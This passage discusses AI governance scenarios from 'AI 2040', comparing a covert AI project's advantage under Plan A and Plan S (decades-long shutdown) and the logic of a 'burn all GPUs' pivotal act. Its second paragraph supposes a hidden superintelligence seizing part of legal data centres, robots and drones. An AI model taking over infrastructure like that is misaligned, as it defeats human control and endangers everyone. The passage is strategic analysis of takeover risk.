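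A covert project could gain a larger advantage if AI development had been shut down everywhere else. AI 2040 includes an alternative called Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development for decades. Some readers wanted to destroy the chip factories as well. One author replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would have little strategic advantage under Plan A but might have one under Plan S. By 2040 such a project could have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else had anything comparable.

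The reader who had suggested destroying the factories was not convinced. This reader thought spies would have a better than 70% chance of exposing the project, and that a hidden AI would have less to seize in a world without advanced chips or robots. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secret superintelligence might take over a few per cent of the enormous legal data centres and use existing robots and drones.

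Both arguments are relevant to a pivotal act. An actor that destroyed the data centres it knew about would leave a surviving project with fewer data centres to seize, but also with fewer competitors. The actor could use its own AI to defend against the survivor if it kept that AI running. But if it destroyed its own chips too, as "burn all GPUs" implies, the project it had failed to find might be the most capable AI project left in the world.
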